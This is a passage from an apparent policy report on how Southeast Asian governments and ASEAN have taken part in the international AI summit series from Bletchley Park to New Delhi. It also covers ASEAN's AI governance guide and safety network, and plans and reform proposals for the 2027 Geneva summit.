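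Cambodia, Thailand and Myanmar all signed for the first time in Paris or later. By then, hosts were inviting many more governments and writing much less about severe risks from frontier AI. These changes came at about the same time, so the signatures alone are not enough to tell which one led the three countries to sign.

The Paris summit's wider agenda probably mattered to Cambodia. In March 2025, a month after the summit, officials and UN staff met to prepare the country's first national AI strategy. In *Workshop on "Prepare Cambodia for Artificial Intelligence"*, the UN's resident coordinator, Jo Scheuer, welcomed Cambodia's signature of the Paris Statement and linked AI to farming, education, jobs and public services. Cambodia expects to leave the UN's category of least developed countries by the end of the decade and hopes to be a high-income country by 2050. The statement's aims of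 wider access and smaller digital divides fitted those plans much better than a declaration about the most advanced models would have. Cambodia signed again in New Delhi, where access was the main theme.

Thailand signed the Paris Statement but not the New Delhi Declaration. The Paris Statement named the UNESCO forum in Thailand as a place for governments to continue their work, which gave Thailand a specific reason to like it. The New Delhi Declaration has no equivalent. That might help to explain why Thailand signed only the Paris text, but this is only an inference from the wording. Nothing in the New Delhi text seems likely to have offended a government that had accepted the longer and more detailed Paris Statement.

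Myanmar's only signature, in New Delhi, probably has more to do with the host. Myanmar's military seized power in 2021, which made an invitation from Britain or France unlikely, but India shares a long border with the country and has kept working relations with its rulers. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka also signed in New Delhi, and none of them had signed an earlier text. India seems to have been able to bring in neighbours that European hosts could not.

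### Malaysia and Vietnam attended without signing

Malaysia was closely involved with the New Delhi summit but did not sign its declaration. On 21 January 2026, the High Commission of India in Kuala Lumpur (2026) held an official pre-summit event. Malaysia's National AI Office was the event's strategic partner, according to MIBC (2026), a business group that took part. Government officials, companies and technical experts discussed AI governance, safety, training and practical uses.

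The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, made an official visit to Malaysia shortly before the New Delhi summit. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the visit had reinforced his country's commitment to a fairer global AI system. Malay Mail (2026) quoted him as saying Malaysia was "honoured to be invited" to the summit.

Gobind then represented Malaysia at the summit, as Reddy (2026) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Impact Summit 2026*, a column for the Malaysian news agency Bernama. He spoke on a ministerial panel about international coordination on AI safety. Twentytwo13's *Gobind* (2026) reports that he wanted a "modular" framework for Southeast Asia because a single set of rules would not suit its countries, which are at different stages of digital development.

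Like many other countries, Malaysia attended the summit without signing. About 30 more countries took part than had signed when it closed. But probably few of the other non-signers had such close contact with the host beforehand.

Vietnam's case is similar, but it attended the Paris summit instead. Bui Hoang Phuong, a deputy minister of information and communications, led its delegation and reaffirmed Vietnam's commitment to using AI for development and to international cooperation, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reaffirms commitment to AI development cooperation*. The day after the summit ended, he spoke at the French trade ministry's business forum on Southeast Asia. Despite taking part, Vietnam did not sign the Paris Statement.

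India tried to interest Vietnam in the next summit too. The Embassy of India in Hanoi's *Conference on ‘Opportunities and Efforts of India and Vietnam in Digital Transformation’* describes a conference at which an Indian official explained how the summit's seven themes matched Vietnam's aims. It is unclear whether Vietnam sent a delegation to New Delhi, but it did not sign there either.

### Why five states have never signed

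The Southeast Asian states that missed the first two summits were probably not invited. Britain had room for few governments, and the hosts in Seoul reused most of Britain's guest list. Ee and Kraprayoon call the summits "club-based" and note that Thailand and Vietnam were not at Bletchley Park. Britain would have had obvious reasons to choose Singapore, its new strategic partner, and Indonesia, the only Southeast Asian member of the G20.

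*Missing SEA(t)*, an opinion article from Glimpse from the Globe, argues that hosts usually invited countries with advanced AI research, and that most Southeast Asian states spend less than 1% of their GDP on research and development. But the British guest list, which included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines, does not support this explanation. The article also quotes an index of governments' readiness for AI, in which Malaysia scored 67.4 in 2022, behind Singapore's 84.1 but more than twice Cambodia's 31.2. Yet Cambodia has signed two texts and Malaysia none. The article says that Singapore was the only Southeast Asian delegation in Seoul, but the Philippines was there too.

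Exclusion cannot explain what happened later, because Vietnam attended the Paris summit and Malaysia attended the one in New Delhi, so both governments had the chance to learn what was in the text and ask to sign it.

A shortage of specialist officials is a more plausible reason for Laos and Timor-Leste. Chua and colleagues found that governments across the region share problems such as poor data, weak cybersecurity and limited capacity. A ministry with few AI specialists may prefer to have them work on a national strategy rather than a foreign summit. But signing a summit declaration does not require many specialists. Seychelles, which has a smaller population than Brunei, Laos or Timor-Leste, signed the New Delhi Declaration, and Cambodia signed in Paris before it had a national AI strategy.

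A lack of capacity is an even weaker explanation for Malaysia and Vietnam. Malaysia has a national AI office and hosted a regional AI summit in 2025. Vietnam's AI law had taken effect by early March 2026, and the US-ASEAN Business Council called Vietnam the first country in Southeast Asia to put such rules into force. A government that can write and enforce an AI law has the capacity to assess a short declaration.

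Some observers attribute the absences to rivalry between the United States and China. *Glimpse from the Globe* argues that Southeast Asian governments avoid fully engaging in the summits because they do not want to appear to join either side, and it groups the British summit with events for America's partners. Governments in the region do worry about appearing to take sides. Chua and colleagues advise them to handle great-power rivalry pragmatically. Ee and Kraprayoon describe a "delicate balancing act" between the two powers and add that China often targets countries in the region for cyber-espionage.

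The pattern of signatures does not fit this explanation well:

| Text | United States | China | Southeast Asian signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | 3 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Did not sign | 3 |
| Paris Statement | Did not sign | Signed | 4 |
| New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | 5 |

Fear of taking sides between the United States and China probably does not explain why Malaysia and Vietnam stayed away. That fear should have made the Seoul statement the hardest text to sign, because China did not sign it, and the New Delhi Declaration the easiest, because both powers did. Malaysia and Vietnam signed neither. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore signed in Seoul without China, and Indonesia and Singapore signed in Paris without the United States. A government could also stay neutral by attending a summit without signing, but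 in New Delhi it could have signed alongside both powers.

Other priorities are a better explanation, though harder to test. Vietnam was preparing its own law and preferred to deal with India directly. In May 2026 its science minister, Vu Hai Quan, and his Indian counterpart exchanged a memorandum on digital technology that covers AI. *Vietnam and India Promote Strategic Cooperation in Digital Technology and Rare Earths* (Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2026) reported the agreement alongside deals on rare earths, so AI was one part of a larger economic relationship. Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025, and Gobind talked in New Delhi about a regional framework rather than a global one.

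States that don't attend the summits or sign their statements can still take part in the UN's work on AI. Scheuer pointed out that 58 countries had signed the Paris Statement, whereas all 193 UN members had adopted the Pact for the Future, which includes the Global Digital Compact.

None of this explains why a government would refuse to sign a text that commits it to almost nothing. Gobind's dislike of uniform rules cannot be the reason, because the New Delhi Declaration contains no rules and describes nearly everything in it as voluntary. A slow approval process might have delayed a signature, but India accepted several late signatures.

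The most likely reason Malaysia and Vietnam did not sign may be that signing offered them very little. Governments at the New Delhi summit described the Trusted AI Commons as a platform that "all can access and adapt", and the Global AI Impact Commons is a public website. Malaysian and Vietnamese ministries can use both without signing. When signing makes so little difference, an unconvinced official or a missed deadline could be enough to keep a country off the list. Neither government has given a reason that would settle the question. There is even less evidence for Brunei, Laos and Timor-Leste, whose missing signatures do not show whether they attended.

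### What the participants changed or gained

The clearest sign of Southeast Asian influence is one sentence in the New Delhi Declaration, which mentions a network of research institutions proposed by the science group that Singapore co-chaired. Singapore's digital ministry says the network will be virtual and use a shared digital platform to connect researchers and companies that want to use AI to speed up scientific discovery.

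The ministry also said that the summit had endorsed the creation of the network, but in the declaration governments only "take note" of it. Singapore shared the work with India and Canada, so it deserves only part of the credit for that sentence.

Indonesia and the Philippines may have had similar influence through their own groups. The order in which the Business Council names the countries suggests that Indonesia co-chaired the group that produced the collection of successful AI projects, and that the Philippines co-chaired the one that produced the principles and handbook on skills. A co-chair has a better chance than most governments of deciding what a group discusses, but the finished documents do not show who proposed what.

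Influence on the earlier texts is even harder to trace. In Seoul, ministers recognised "the need for testing methodologies considering cultural and linguistic diversity", which is very close to what Singapore presented in Paris nine months later. Singapore may have asked for this wording, but India, Kenya, Japan and several other governments at the meeting had the same interest.

Southeast Asian governments have had less success with online scam centres, a problem that affects them more than almost anyone else. Criminal groups run large centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a UN estimate that hundreds of thousands of people work in them, many of them trafficked, and another estimate that Americans lost $3.5 billion to the groups in 2023. AI can help scammers imitate voices, write convincing messages and talk to many victims at once.

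The commentary called for safety tests that reflect how these groups really operate, including their money and skill. It argued that tests designed without this knowledge could misjudge how much an AI model helps them. In one early trial, AI agents completed a scam from start to finish only 36% of the time. That figure dates from early 2025 at the latest, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

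Neither the ministers in Seoul nor the governments in New Delhi mentioned fraud in the texts they signed. Three Southeast Asian states signed the Seoul text, and five signed the New Delhi one, including Cambodia and Myanmar, where many of the scam centres are. These states did not get fraud, one of the region's most serious AI risks, into either text, or perhaps did not try. This weakens the argument that the region's main problem is that too few of its states take part.

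Singapore has gained the most from taking part. It has working relationships with other testing institutes, access to their methods and a reputation for multilingual testing. Much of this comes from the network of institutes and Singapore's decision to fund its own, rather than from signing declarations. Indonesia and the Philippines have signed nearly as many texts but have not gained the same access.

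Other benefits are hard to attribute to the summits. UN agencies were already helping Cambodia assess its readiness for AI, and Scheuer did not present that help as a result of Cambodia's signature. The US-ASEAN Business Council counts more than $50 billion of investment by large cloud companies in Southeast Asia's infrastructure but does not connect it to the summits. The exhibition in New Delhi was a chance to attract partners, but no Southeast Asian country had one of the thirteen pavilions listed in the Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026).

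Malaysia and Vietnam do not seem to have lost much by not signing. Malaysia's minister had a place on a safety panel, and his government worked closely with India before the summit. Vietnam reached a formal agreement with India on AI less than three months after the summit. They may have missed chances to influence the working groups, which matter more than signing, but a signature at the end would not have given them those chances.

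## Has ASEAN taken part as a body?

ASEAN has not signed any of the summit texts as an organisation. The EU is on every published list, the African Union Commission signed the Paris Statement, and a UN agency signed the New Delhi Declaration.

There is also no clear public record that anyone attended a summit on ASEAN's behalf. The British guest list for Bletchley Park names seven multilateral bodies, including the OECD and UNESCO, but not ASEAN. For the later summits, there is no known invitation to its Secretariat in Jakarta or speech by its Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn. The Paris and New Delhi summits were so large that he could have sat in the audience with little record of it.

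ASEAN's member states take turns to chair it for a year, and the chair often speaks for the group. These countries held the post when the summits took place:

| Summit | ASEAN chair | Did the chair sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Indonesia | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Laos | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Malaysia | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Philippines | Yes |

Indonesia and the Philippines signed for themselves, and neither list describes them as representing ASEAN.

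Kao does speak about AI at other meetings. In October 2025 he addressed a UK-ASEAN AI summit in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *AI Can Be A Force For Empowerment Through ASEAN-UK Collaboration* (2025), but that event was not part of the series. The following July he spoke at a high-level meeting in Shanghai, held alongside China's World AI Conference. In his *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), he went through the main international efforts to govern AI, naming the UN's Global Dialogue, the American AI Action Plan, China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the EU's AI Act, but none of the four summits. The Chinese setting probably doesn't explain the omission, since he included American and European initiatives.

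### Why ASEAN seldom signs as one

The ASEAN Charter gives the organisation legal personality, so it could join a declaration in its own name. But the Charter makes consultation and consensus the basic principle for decisions, and the members have not given the Secretariat power to decide for them. The Secretary-General can present ASEAN's views abroad only in line with policies and a mandate that the members have approved. In Shanghai, Kao kept mostly to texts that ASEAN had already adopted or planned to adopt.

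If a summit host sent ASEAN a draft declaration three weeks before the meeting, the Secretariat would have to pass it to eleven governments, each of which would consult its own ministries. A single objection or slow reply could stop ASEAN from signing. ASEAN's leaders generally meet only twice a year, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). EU member states also had to approve the Paris text, but their written vote took about a day.

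ASEAN's members often sign agreements individually, even ASEAN's own. In November 2026 their ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which sets common rules for digital trade and provides for cooperation on AI. Kao described it as legally binding. The members can therefore make firm commitments by consensus, but negotiations on this agreement began in 2023, and took longer than any summit host could wait.

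The members are also at different stages of AI policy. Vietnam has an AI law in force, while Cambodia was still preparing its first national AI strategy in 2025. A regional study by the ASEAN Foundation found uneven digital maturity and institutional capacity, as reported in Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). The foundation's director, Piti Srisangnam, said that AI use was growing "faster than our systems' ability to guide it".

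These differences would make it hard for ASEAN to agree on a detailed text about testing frontier models. They do much less to explain why ASEAN didn't sign in New Delhi. Governments there mostly took note of voluntary projects, and ASEAN's members have accepted equally soft wording in their own declarations. Perhaps nobody asked ASEAN to sign, or no member thought signing was worth the work of getting eleven approvals.

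### How the EU and the African Union differ

| | European Union | African Union | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 | 55 | 11 |
| Power over AI rules | Makes laws that bind its members | Adopts a strategy that members apply as they choose | Adopts guides and declarations that members apply as they choose |
| Main AI text | AI Act, 2024 | Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, 2024 |
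| Summit texts signed | All | Paris only | None |

The EU's treaties allow it to make law for its single market, and it used that power to pass the AI Act. The European Commission has an AI Office that supervises the developers of general-purpose models. A summit host that wants European governments to keep a promise about AI therefore has a practical reason to invite the EU itself.

The African Union is a better comparison for ASEAN, because it has no similar power to regulate AI in its member states. African ministers endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, seven months before the Paris summit, and the Paris Statement lists it among existing international initiatives. The African Union Commission signed the statement, although only seven African states did. So an organisation can sign a summit text even if it doesn't make law and most of its members don't sign.

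ASEAN also had a common AI policy by then. Its Guide was older than the African strategy, but the Paris Statement does not mention the Guide. The African Union Commission had officials who could sign and a host willing to list them, and ASEAN may have lacked one or both. But the African Union is missing from the New Delhi list, so its place is not secure.

### What ASEAN has built instead

ASEAN's digital ministers released the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at their meeting in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024, where they also issued ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024). According to VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, the Guide is for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional AI technologies" in commercial settings. In practice, that covers systems that sort, score or predict, but not chatbots or image generators.

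The Guide has seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability. It also gives practical advice on who in a company should be responsible for AI, how far people should be involved in the AI's decisions, how to manage data and models, and how to communicate with users.

Under the Guide, for example, a bank that wants AI to assess loan applications would consider how likely a wrong decision is and how badly it would hurt the applicant. It could then have an employee approve every decision, have someone supervise the system and step in when necessary, or let the system decide alone. The bank makes this choice itself, and no ASEAN regulator checks it.

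The ministers also included recommendations for governments, and hoped to make national rules compatible so that companies could work across the region more easily. At the same meeting they agreed to set up a specialised group, now called the Working Group on AI Governance.

ASEAN added two documents in 2025. The first expands the Guide to cover generative AI, whose risks include invented facts and deepfakes. The second, the Responsible AI Roadmap, runs to 2030 and is meant for governments rather than companies. Kao said it gives them "practical tools" to implement responsible AI.

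He also called the original Guide a "baseline standard" for the region. That term is too strong, because a baseline is usually a minimum that everyone meets, and a member could ignore the Guide without breaking any ASEAN commitment.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

On 26 October 2025 ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to create the ASEAN AI Safety Network, also called ASEAN AI SAFE. *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, published by CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy, describes the network's work as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, building skills and helping governments develop safeguards. The network will support the Working Group and the regular meeting of senior digital officials. Participation is voluntary, and the declaration is non-binding.

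None of these tasks requires the network to test models, so despite its name it is not much like the British or Singaporean AI safety institute. The leaders also took a broader view of safety than the hosts at Bletchley Park did, mentioning misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and the members' uneven technical capacity. The Seoul and New Delhi texts leave out fraud.

The leaders named civil society, universities and industry as partners, but the declaration doesn't specify how much influence these partners will have. Campaigners and trade unions had wanted a similar role at the first summit.

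Malaysia did most of the preparation for the network. A government-backed centre there ran the feasibility studies and consulted the other members, according to Gonzalez in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. Malaysia made the network one of its economic priorities as ASEAN chair in 2025 and will host it. In January 2026 its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

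The funding is less clear. The leaders asked ministers to design a "sustainable funding model" and told Malaysia to return with a formal proposal. Neither ASEAN nor Malaysia seems to have published a budget since. A small secretariat could organise training and share research cheaply, but a testing programme like Britain's would need a large contribution from a member or an outside partner.

It is also slightly unclear whether the declaration covers Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN at the summit where the leaders adopted it. They did so as "the Member States" of ASEAN (ASEAN, 2025). But Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists only ten states as responsible for implementing the declaration, without Timor-Leste. The database may have used the old list of members.

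The network was still not formally in place in July 2026, when Kao said it would be "within this year". No public confirmation has followed. A delay of a few months would not be unusual, because ministers had to settle the structure and funding first, but it means there is no work to assess yet.

At a meeting with ASEAN's leaders in Manila on 17 November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, highlighted the launch of a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). The Russian news site 72news, citing the Japanese agency Kyodo, said the partners would exchange information and good practice. Japan belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so the partnership could bring the network's expertise to ASEAN members outside it. It is unclear whether ASEAN AI SAFE will run ASEAN's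 side of the partnership.

### Did ASEAN and the summits influence each other?

Like the summit texts, the Guide is voluntary, favours innovation and leaves each government to write its own rules. But the early summits dealt with different problems. The companies in Seoul promised to decide when a frontier model would be too dangerous to develop or release, whereas the Guide helps an ordinary company decide how closely to supervise the AI it uses. The Guide's advice does not cover the risks discussed at Bletchley Park.

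ASEAN probably did not take its approach from the Bletchley Park summit, because it was already asking technology companies for comments on a draft of the Guide in October 2023, the month before the summit.

The Guide could have influenced the summits, because ASEAN released it more than three months before the Seoul summit, where ministers gave much more space to innovation. However, South Korea had its own industrial reasons for that change. The Paris signatories then left the Guide out when they named other international initiatives, which makes it less likely that it had shaped their thinking.

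A shared origin explains the likeness better. The OECD had adopted principles on transparency, fairness and accountability in 2019, and many governments borrowed from them. Singapore also connects the Guide to the summits. The Guide's practical advice closely follows the framework Singapore had written for its own companies, and Singapore is the only Southeast Asian state in the summits' inner group. Singaporean officials could have carried ideas between the two, but the texts do not show that they did.

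The case that the summits influenced ASEAN is stronger for the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Kao said it fitted "global calls for an international network to tackle AI safety risks". Governments had made such a call in Seoul, and their international network, which included Singapore, first met eleven months before ASEAN's declaration. ASEAN also chose the word "safety" after Britain and the United States removed it from their institutes' names. ASEAN probably took the idea of a network at least partly from the summits, although its leaders gave the network their own list of risks.

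In November 2026 ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on AI for small businesses that reads much like the New Delhi Declaration. According to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*, they called for affordable tools, reliable internet connections and AI training, and encouraged members to strengthen voluntary rules under their own national laws. Five ASEAN members had endorsed similar aims in New Delhi nine months earlier. But the resemblance may well be a coincidence, because small firms are central to the region's economies and ASEAN had worked on their problems long before India chose its summit theme.

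### Proposals for a common voice

Adrian Marcellus, who heads the Malaysian centre that prepared the ASEAN AI Safety Network, told GovInsider that the aim was to combine the members' strengths and get a "better voice on the global stage". Chua and colleagues think Southeast Asian views are under-represented in discussions of AI safety. They want ASEAN to bring national approaches closer, so that differing strategies do not cause friction, and to strengthen cooperation on research, training and risk management.

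Kao said in Shanghai that "a broader coalition" should shape AI governance together with the largest powers. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, called in November 2026 for ASEAN countries to form an independent AI policy, according to 72news, which was repeating another Russian outlet. Neither appeal included a plan for who would speak for the region or at which meetings.

A joint ASEAN position would most help members that have never signed a summit text. Laos or Timor-Leste could contribute to it without preparing its own delegation. A host might also find it easier to give ASEAN one seat than to invite eleven governments.

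Some of the obstacles come from how ASEAN itself works. A position that all eleven members must approve is likely to be vague, and the summit texts already contain plenty of vague language. The modular framework that Gobind prefers suits ASEAN's internal rules but would be harder to present as a single position. Singapore also has less to gain than its neighbours, because it already has access to the testing network and might have to soften its views to speak for the whole group.

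Competition between outside partners is another difficulty. In Manila in November 2026, Malaysia called for closer cooperation between ASEAN and China on AI governance and regulatory safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). The next day, Takaichi highlighted the new partnership with Japan. ASEAN can work with both countries and prefers to, but agreeing on common standards could force its members to choose between them, which they have so far avoided.

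ASEAN's members would find it easier to agree on a narrower position. In January 2026 the ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Meeting issued its *Joint Statement on Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which shows that the members can speak together on AI when the text and the partner suit them. Fraud would be a sensible subject for the summits, because ASEAN's leaders have already named it in a declaration and other governments also want to stop the scam centres.

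### What the Philippines and Singapore plan to do as chair

The Philippines gave AI a prominent place in its year as chair. In November 2025, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. launched an agenda that Geducos (2025), in *ASEAN 2026 to focus on responsible AI use*, described as "anchored on ethical and responsible use" of the technology. The main results a year later, the declaration on small businesses and the signing of the digital economy agreement, were mostly about growth and trade. The Philippines also co-chaired a working group for the New Delhi summit during its term, but as a state rather than for ASEAN.

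Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, received the ASEAN chair's gavel in Manila on 17 November 2026. His theme for 2027 is "Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships". CNA reports in *Singapore to push for single ASEAN market, closer energy and digital links* that he urged ASEAN to use AI and strengthen its links in finance, digital technology and energy. His minister Josephine Teo had said in June that Singapore would build on the Philippines' work to help small firms adopt AI. Baharudin (2026) reports in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* that the plans include shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders.

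The two chairs therefore have similar priorities, and neither has made representing ASEAN at the summits one of them. But Singapore, the Southeast Asian state with the most experience of the summits, will be chair when Geneva hosts the next one in June 2027. It could read out a short statement there that all the members had approved beforehand. ASEAN would not have to sign the declaration, and its digital ministers could agree on the statement's wording at their annual meeting, usually held in January or February.

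## Can the summits still matter after New Delhi?

The Geneva summit will probably be much smaller than the one in New Delhi, but it could be more ambitious. Switzerland plans to bring together ministers responsible for AI on 21 and 22 June 2027. In November 2026 its government said it was ready to work for international minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models. Governments have not dealt with those risks in detail in a summit text since the ministers' statement in Seoul. But the Swiss have little money for the event and would rather focus on subjects where nearly everyone agrees.

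### What Switzerland is planning

The Federal Council (2026), Switzerland's government, set two priorities in August under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". It wants to promote AI "as a driver of prosperity and progress for all" and encourage its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job is to coordinate the preparations, attract senior participants and suggest initiatives the summit could launch.

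The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about CHF 6 million. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Swiss communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA), compares an earlier budget of CHF 5 million with what previous hosts spent. It puts the cost of the Bletchley Park summit at about CHF 43 million. For Paris, one paper gives €13 million excluding security, and another gives about CHF 11 million.

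The Geneva summit can be cheaper partly because it will take place alongside AI for Good, which attracts more than 5,000 people. The Swiss government can pay for the core meeting and leave most of the surrounding programme to others. It is also seeking contributions from cantons, companies, foundations and universities, and has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes.

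The other saving comes from inviting ministers rather than heads of government, whose security and protocol would have added several million francs. Officials accepted that leaders would attract more attention, but thought the difference would be smaller in Switzerland, which has no powerful president. Inviting ministers has a drawback, because negotiators can use a leader's prestige to get promises from other governments, as Velasco and colleagues pointed out. But ministers can still agree on something substantial, as they did in Seoul, where they, rather than the leaders, planned the risk thresholds.

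Some of Switzerland's reasons for wanting the summit have little to do with AI risk. The minister in charge, Albert Rösti, told a business audience in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Officials also wanted to protect Geneva's position as a centre of diplomacy. They worried that UN headquarters would move digital policy to New York, that other cities would attract international organisations, and that American policy would shrink the ones already in Geneva.

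Rösti also wants to create stable and effective processes for international dialogue on AI, NDTV (2026) reported. This could be the most useful part of the plan, since each host now largely starts over. But the phrase could cover anything from a fixed calendar to a new secretariat. People consulted in April for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) wanted something more practical and suggested tools that governments could keep using after the summit, along with AI infrastructure that outsiders can audit.

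Plans for the United Arab Emirates in 2028 are at a much earlier stage. When the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the Geneva summit, he said Switzerland looked forward to working with the Emirates, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The two hosts are partly competitors, because the Swiss officials had named the Gulf states among those seeking influence over digital governance by attracting international organisations. A summit in the Emirates would be an obvious occasion to ask why the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati signatory of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had published no framework by December 2025.

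### Have the events of 2026 changed the Geneva agenda?

Calls to slow development and incidents involving AI agents made severe risks more prominent in the summer and autumn of 2026. The official theme and priorities for Geneva have not changed since August, although the Swiss Federal Office of Communications had written that the framework should remain "sufficiently open to accommodate developments in a rapidly evolving field".

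Most of the visible pressure has come from the Swiss parliament. Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that members from every group in the National Council, the lower house, called at the start of October for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit. They said being a good host was not enough for Switzerland. They wanted verifiable results instead of another non-binding declaration, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*.

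The government then responded to two proposals, both in the form of motions, which instruct it to act if parliament adopts them:

| Proposal | What the government would have to do | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motion by Linda de Ventura and 14 others | Use the summit to start work on a legally binding agreement to control severe AI risks | Opposed, though it shares some of the concern |
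| Cross-party motions | Work at the summit towards coordinated minimum standards for extreme risks, and support a network for independent testing and verification | Ready to accept |

The first answer comes from Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) and the second from cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The two are reasonably compatible, because governments can adopt minimum standards without a treaty and Rösti had already said that Switzerland would support a minimal form of international regulation.

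The government gave no reasons for accepting the cross-party motions, cash.ch noted, so it is unclear whether the incidents affected its decision. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backed the motions, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government had hesitated at first but was now speaking more ambitiously about the summit at public events. He has an interest in presenting the motions as a success, and parliament still has to vote on them.

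Even if parliament adopts the motions, Switzerland cannot make other governments agree. Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who represents the country in international AI talks, said in SATW's *Geneva as a stage* (2026) that Switzerland would concentrate on subjects that could win the broadest possible consensus. Broad consensus on extreme risk is not easy to reach. India left the subject out of the New Delhi Declaration, which gained 90 signatories.

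The technical work is also unfinished. In July 2026 the network of AI safety institutes still had no agreed method for the tests that risk thresholds would need, so ministers are unlikely to agree on a precise threshold in Geneva. They could more easily agree on a procedure, such as independent testing of powerful models before release. Switzerland is not a member of the network, so it would depend on other countries' testers for much of the detail.

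Burnham's call for a G20 agreement also suggests that Britain, which started the summits, has another forum in mind for at least some of the work.

### The forums that now overlap with the summits

| Forum | Who takes part | Purpose | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series | Governments invited by the host, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Chosen largely by each host | Voluntary declarations, and separate promises by companies |
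| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, with outside groups | Discussion of how to govern AI | No binding rules |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity | Regular assessments of the evidence | Only what its own reports conclude |
| US–China dialogue | The United States and China | Talks between the two main AI powers | Whatever the two governments agree for themselves |

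The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue and the scientific panel in August 2025. After its first meeting in Geneva, the Dialogue is due to meet in New York in 2027. Every country can take part, including the Southeast Asian states that have never signed a summit text. They can raise their concerns there, but writing testing standards through a discussion among 193 governments would be slow.

The UN panel overlaps most with the International AI Safety Report, which has already narrowed its scope to reduce duplication. The panel has the stronger claim to represent the world, while the Report covers the most capable models in more detail, and governments may find both useful for now.

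The United States and China announced their dialogue in September 2026. Together they could probably do more about severe risks than the other 191 UN members combined, because they control most of the computing power and are home to most of the leading developers. But no other country takes part in the dialogue. If the two agreed, for example, to warn each other about a dangerous AI system, Indonesia or Kenya would have no right to the same warning.

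Only the summits have brought both powers together with dozens of other governments and the companies to agree on texts about AI. That is an advantage, even if the two have seldom signed the same text. Schneider wants to connect the existing forums rather than replace them. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, he names the UN's Internet Governance Forum, AI for Good and the OECD among those he hopes to bring together. He also promised help for groups with few resources, which could otherwise struggle to keep track of so many meetings.

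Geneva has a practical advantage for small governments, because most already have diplomats there who deal with the UN. Brunei, Laos and Timor-Leste could each send someone to the summit without paying for a delegation from home.

### How the series could be reformed

The most detailed proposals for reform come from a January 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, researchers from Google DeepMind and Henry de Zoete, now of Britain's AI Security Institute, though not all of them agree with every recommendation. They wrote it before the Paris and New Delhi summits, which on several points did almost the opposite of what it recommended.

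**Scope.** They recommended two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the most advanced AI, and governments would focus their declarations on it. Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest, with an agenda chosen by the host. They argued that no other forum was devoted to the most capable systems, and that a very wide agenda would draw the summits into arguments governments already have elsewhere, such as how to regulate social media.

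The paper acknowledges that this could create an artificial division. A hospital might build an ordinary chatbot on a frontier model, for example, so a weakness in the model would concern both tracks. Still, the Paris and New Delhi declarations support the paper's case, because severe risk almost disappeared from the text once the declarations had to cover so many other subjects.

**Participation.** A core group of countries would run Track 1, with the leading AI companies present at least as observers. The criteria could include a country's AI capabilities, its experts, its authority over leading developers, and its laws. The memo suggests these possible members:

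- Asia-Pacific: Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
- Europe: the EU, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom
- North America: Canada and the United States
- Middle East: the United Arab Emirates

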